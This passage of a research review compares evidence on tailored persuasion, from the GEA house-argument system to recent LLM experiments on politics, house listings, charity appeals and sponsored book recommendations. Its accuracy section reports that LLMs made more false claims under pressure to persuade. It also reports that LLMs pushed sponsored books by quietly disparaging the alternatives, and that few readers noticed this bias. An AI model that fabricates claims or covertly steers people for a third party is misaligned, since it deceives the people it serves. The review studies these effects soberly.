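A second candidate came from Moore's university, Edinburgh. Foster and White (2005), in *Assessing the Impact of Adaptive Generation in the COMIC Multimodal Dialogue System*, showed 23 participants a made-up customer's tastes in bathroom tiles and asked which of two descriptions suited that customer better. The participants usually picked the tailored one (p < 0.001). But when Foster and White split up the results, the preference appeared only where the two descriptions differed in how they acknowledged a dislike, as in "although the tiles have a blue colour scheme". Like the MATCH team, they had people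 judge someone else's conversation, and they pointed out that this measures what people perceive, not whether their behaviour changes.

The MATCH team also studied conciseness by asking 21 people whether responses of three lengths contained too little or too much information. On a scale from −2 (far too little) to +2 (far too much), the average ratings were −1.2 for the shortest responses, −0.2 for the middle ones and 0.5 for the longest. *Should I Tell All?*, by Whittaker, Walker and Maloor, appears to describe the same study and reports that people differed widely in how much information they wanted. People clearly noticed length, but the results do not bear on GEA's concise setting, because MATCH's longest recommendations contained about five facts, roughly half as many as GEA's concise arguments.

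## How later language-model studies compare

GEA, MATCH and the Edinburgh tile descriptions relied on handwritten rules. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can write an argument on almost any subject from a short instruction and tailor it using a few lines about the reader. Researchers can now repeat Carenini and Moore's comparison with thousands of people. Most have done so in politics, where they call tailoring personalization or microtargeting.

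### Political arguments

Early results conflicted. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported evidence that political adverts worked better when they suited the reader's personality. A few months later, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit from tailoring messages to demographics.

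In one study, GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on one of four issues, including NATO and sanctions on China. For most of the 8,587 American participants, the prompt contained between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Other participants read an untailored message, a message tailored to the wrong facts, or nothing. Compared with reading nothing, the untailored message raised support for the policy by 6.20 percentage points, the tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The difference between the untailored and tailored messages was not significant (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% range for the effect of tailoring from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference either.

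Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one style of prompt, and they agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result did not show that personalization could never work.

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4, and the researchers gave some opponents sociodemographic data about the participant. The odds of greater agreement after the debate were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 that had the data than with a human opponent, but this figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of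 tailoring. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a 95% range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they changed it to 0.07 after finding a calculation error and cited the study's limited statistical power. Carenini and Moore's result on tailoring also went from significant to marginal, though probably for a different reason.

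The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 LLMs and rated their agreement with statements about it, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after. Before the conversation, everyone also explained their opinion in writing. The researchers tried three ways of using this information:

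- They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included such information, along with details such as age, party and education.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the change.

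### Houses, donations and books

The closest match to GEA in subject is a program called AI Realtor, which Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing*, built to write house listings. An LLM playing an estate agent asks what the buyer values, and the buyer rates the importance of features such as a bright room. AI Realtor then selects a feature if

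s + c(r − r₀) ≥ α

Here *s* is how strongly the house has the feature, from 0 to 1, *r* is the buyer's rating and *r₀* is a baseline rating. The constant *c* sets the strength of personalization, and *α* is the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 when choosing features without personalization. GEA multiplies importance by how good or bad a fact is for the reader, so a serious drawback can pass its threshold, whereas AI Realtor's formula selects only selling points.

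The thesis *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a longer account of the experiment. About 100 people who knew Chicago's housing market each compared ten pairs of listings and chose the description they preferred in each pair. They could also see photographs and basic facts about the house. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The full program's descriptions scored 1318, those from a version without personalization scored 1151, and those by human estate agents scored 947.

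A gap of 167 Elo points means people would prefer the full program's text to the unpersonalized text about 72% of the time. But the unpersonalized version also lacked a step that points out features rare in the area, so tailoring explains only part of the gap. The ratings are also rough, because they imply the full program would beat human agents 89% of the time, while the researchers report a win rate of 70%.

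More importantly, Wu and colleagues measured which text people preferred, not whether it made them like the house more. People can prefer a text without being more persuaded by it. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality in recent experiments changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave to charity.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, did measure behaviour, though with very little money at stake. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, people read six short charity appeals and could give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. People or GPT-4.5 wrote each appeal to suit the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, to suit someone with a mismatched profile, or to suit a general audience. In the first experiment, the researchers found only that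 appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse. In the second, tailoring appeals to the reader helped.

A larger commercial experiment shows how much an LLM can influence a choice, but not how much tailoring contributes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when an LLM recommended books and tried to sell the sponsored ones. The LLMs often personalized their pitch, and conversations with more of this personalization were 11.8 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice. But the researchers did not randomize personalization, and the LLMs may have personalized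 more with people who were easier to persuade.

### The results side by side

The table covers the experiments described above that compared tailored with untailored persuasion. Ranges are 95% intervals.

| Study | Topic | Knowledge of the person | Format | Untailored control | Measure | Sample | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carenini and Moore | A house | Elicited preferences, with weights | Single text | Text for an imaginary average reader | Rating relative to the Hot List | 40, in four groups | +0.55 in z-score; marginal |
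| Hackenburg and Margetts | Four political issues | 1 to 9 demographic and political facts | Single text | GPT-4 without the facts | Support for a policy | 8,587 | −1.37 points (−3.6 to +0.8) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate topics | Sociodemographic data | Conversation | GPT-4 without the data | Agreement after the debate | 900, in 12 conditions | Odds +48.7% (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 707 political issues | Opinion and written reasons, sometimes with demographics | Conversation | LLM without the information | Opinion from 0 to 100 | 76,977 | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
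| Wu and colleagues | House listings | Elicited ratings of features | Single text | AI Realtor without personalization | Preferred text | About 100 | +167 Elo points, partly from another feature |
| Caffier and colleagues | Charity appeals | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Single text | Appeal for everyone | Donations, reactions and ratings | 658 and 642 | Gain in one experiment of two |

GEA's 0.55 cannot be converted into percentage points of attitude change because its unit is the standard deviation of one person's own Hot List ratings, which differs from person to person. For someone who rates the four favourites 8, 8, 7 and 7, the standard deviation is 0.5, so 0.55 is about a quarter of a space on the nine-space scale. For someone who rates them 9, 9, 5 and 5, the standard deviation is 2, so the same score is slightly more than a whole space. On a 0-to-100 scale, these shifts would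 be about 3 points and 14 points.

Even with everyone's original ratings, the comparison would be doubtful, because a z-score rises when someone likes the new house more or likes their other favourites less. The political experiments measured agreement with a statement, without alternatives to rank it against.

### Stated preferences and demographics

The results may be mixed because GEA was given readers' preferences, while many of the political models had to infer them from demographics. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately, or reduced each group to its most common opinion and so produced stereotyped arguments.

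Research on advertising also supports tailoring. In *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalized adverts were generally more effective than generic ones at changing attitudes and intentions to buy.

The main evidence against this explanation is the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose models had people's own opinions and reasons and still gained less than half a point. However, a person's reasons for an opinion don't show how much each new fact would matter to them, which GEA's weights are meant to capture. The untailored models could also learn about people during conversations that averaged seven turns, so the control was probably partly tailored too. Tailoring to demographics did help in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, which is further evidence against the explanation. A direct test would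 give an LLM demographics for one group and stated preferences for another on the same topic, but none of these studies did this.

I think a different contrast between GEA and the LLMs matters at least as much.

GEA's untailored argument scored hardly better than no argument, whereas GPT-4's untailored message moved opinions by about 6 points. GEA's readers already had all the facts, so an argument could only draw their attention to the ones that mattered, and those differ from reader to reader. A political message can give people facts they have never heard, which may persuade many kinds of reader. If so, tailoring adds less in politics, however much the model knows about the person.

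The choice of control also affects whether tailoring appears to work. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts's untailored message raised support by 8.37 points, the tailored one by 5.62 and the wrongly tailored one by only 0.96. The difference between the last two was significant, so without the untailored message, tailoring would have looked clearly successful. MATCH's only control was a wrongly tailored message. GEA's control falls between the untailored and wrongly tailored kinds. It was written for a reader who cares equally about every aspect of a house, and there may be no such reader. An argument built on the average weights of real buyers might have done better.

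### Small samples

The other explanation is that small studies tend to overestimate effects. The p-value in the GEA study suggests that the benefit of tailoring was roughly 0.8 to 1 within-group standard deviation. If political opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of around 25, the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found is about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need tens of thousands of people per group to reliably detect an effect that small.

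Some of the other results fit this explanation. The debate experiment had a large estimate with a very wide range, and the gain in donations appeared in only one of two similar experiments. But Hackenburg and Margetts had far fewer participants than the later British experiments, and their estimate was negative. The studies also differ in topic, control and measure as well as sample size, so the table cannot show how much of the difference between their results is due to exaggeration.

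The main meta-analysis of LLM persuasion compares LLMs with human persuaders rather than separating these influences. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference between the two (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). One test suggested that small studies gave systematically different results from large ones (p = 0.018), though a second method found no sign of missing studies. Only one of the 12 estimates came from a personalized LLM, so the analysis provides little evidence about tailoring. Its average is also out of date, because it covers models no newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI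 more persuasive.

Small samples are therefore a good reason to expect GEA's true effect to be well below 0.55, but not to expect it to be as small as the effect in politics. The difference in subject and the lack of new facts could both make tailoring more useful in arguments about a house.

### How much to say

Carenini and Moore's firmer result, that about 10 pieces of evidence worked better than about 16, seems to conflict with the LLM findings. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective strategy, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The strategies also differed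 in other ways, so the extra claims may not have caused the whole gain.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given the differences in what the extra material was and how people received it. GEA's longer argument added the points that mattered least to the reader. A lower threshold for including points could also let in more drawbacks, which an LLM instructed to persuade had no need to mention. GEA's readers got everything in one text, while people in the political experiments got new claims during conversations that averaged nine minutes.

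The commercial studies give mixed evidence on whether more detail helps. In the book experiment, LLMs promoting sponsored books wrote 67 more words about them than about other books, and people chose sponsored books more often when the alternatives were described briefly and flatly. Some of AI Realtor's readers liked a description because it got to the point faster, while others wanted as much detail as possible. Carenini and Moore kept the available facts fixed and varied only how many the text mentioned. Neither commercial study did this, so neither directly contradicts their result.

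### Accuracy

GEA could choose a flattering adjective, but it could not invent a feature such as a garden. LLMs can make things up, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that pressure to persuade made this worse. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

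The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims also did not persuade better once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. GEA may therefore have lost little persuasiveness by being restricted to known facts, except that the restriction also ruled out new facts.

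AI Realtor shows that an LLM can work under a similar restriction. The program gives the model the property's recorded attributes, and in checks by GPT-4o and by people, its listings were about as accurate as those of human agents, or more accurate. Accurate listings were not always clear, however, and one reader dismissed a claim that a flat was in the "top 2% for amenities" as nonsense.

An accurate text can also mislead by what it emphasizes. In the book experiment, outright fabrication was rare. The techniques most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats about the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. This resembles the strategy that Carenini and Moore sketched for arguments with a higher target. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive LLMs reported noticing any bias.
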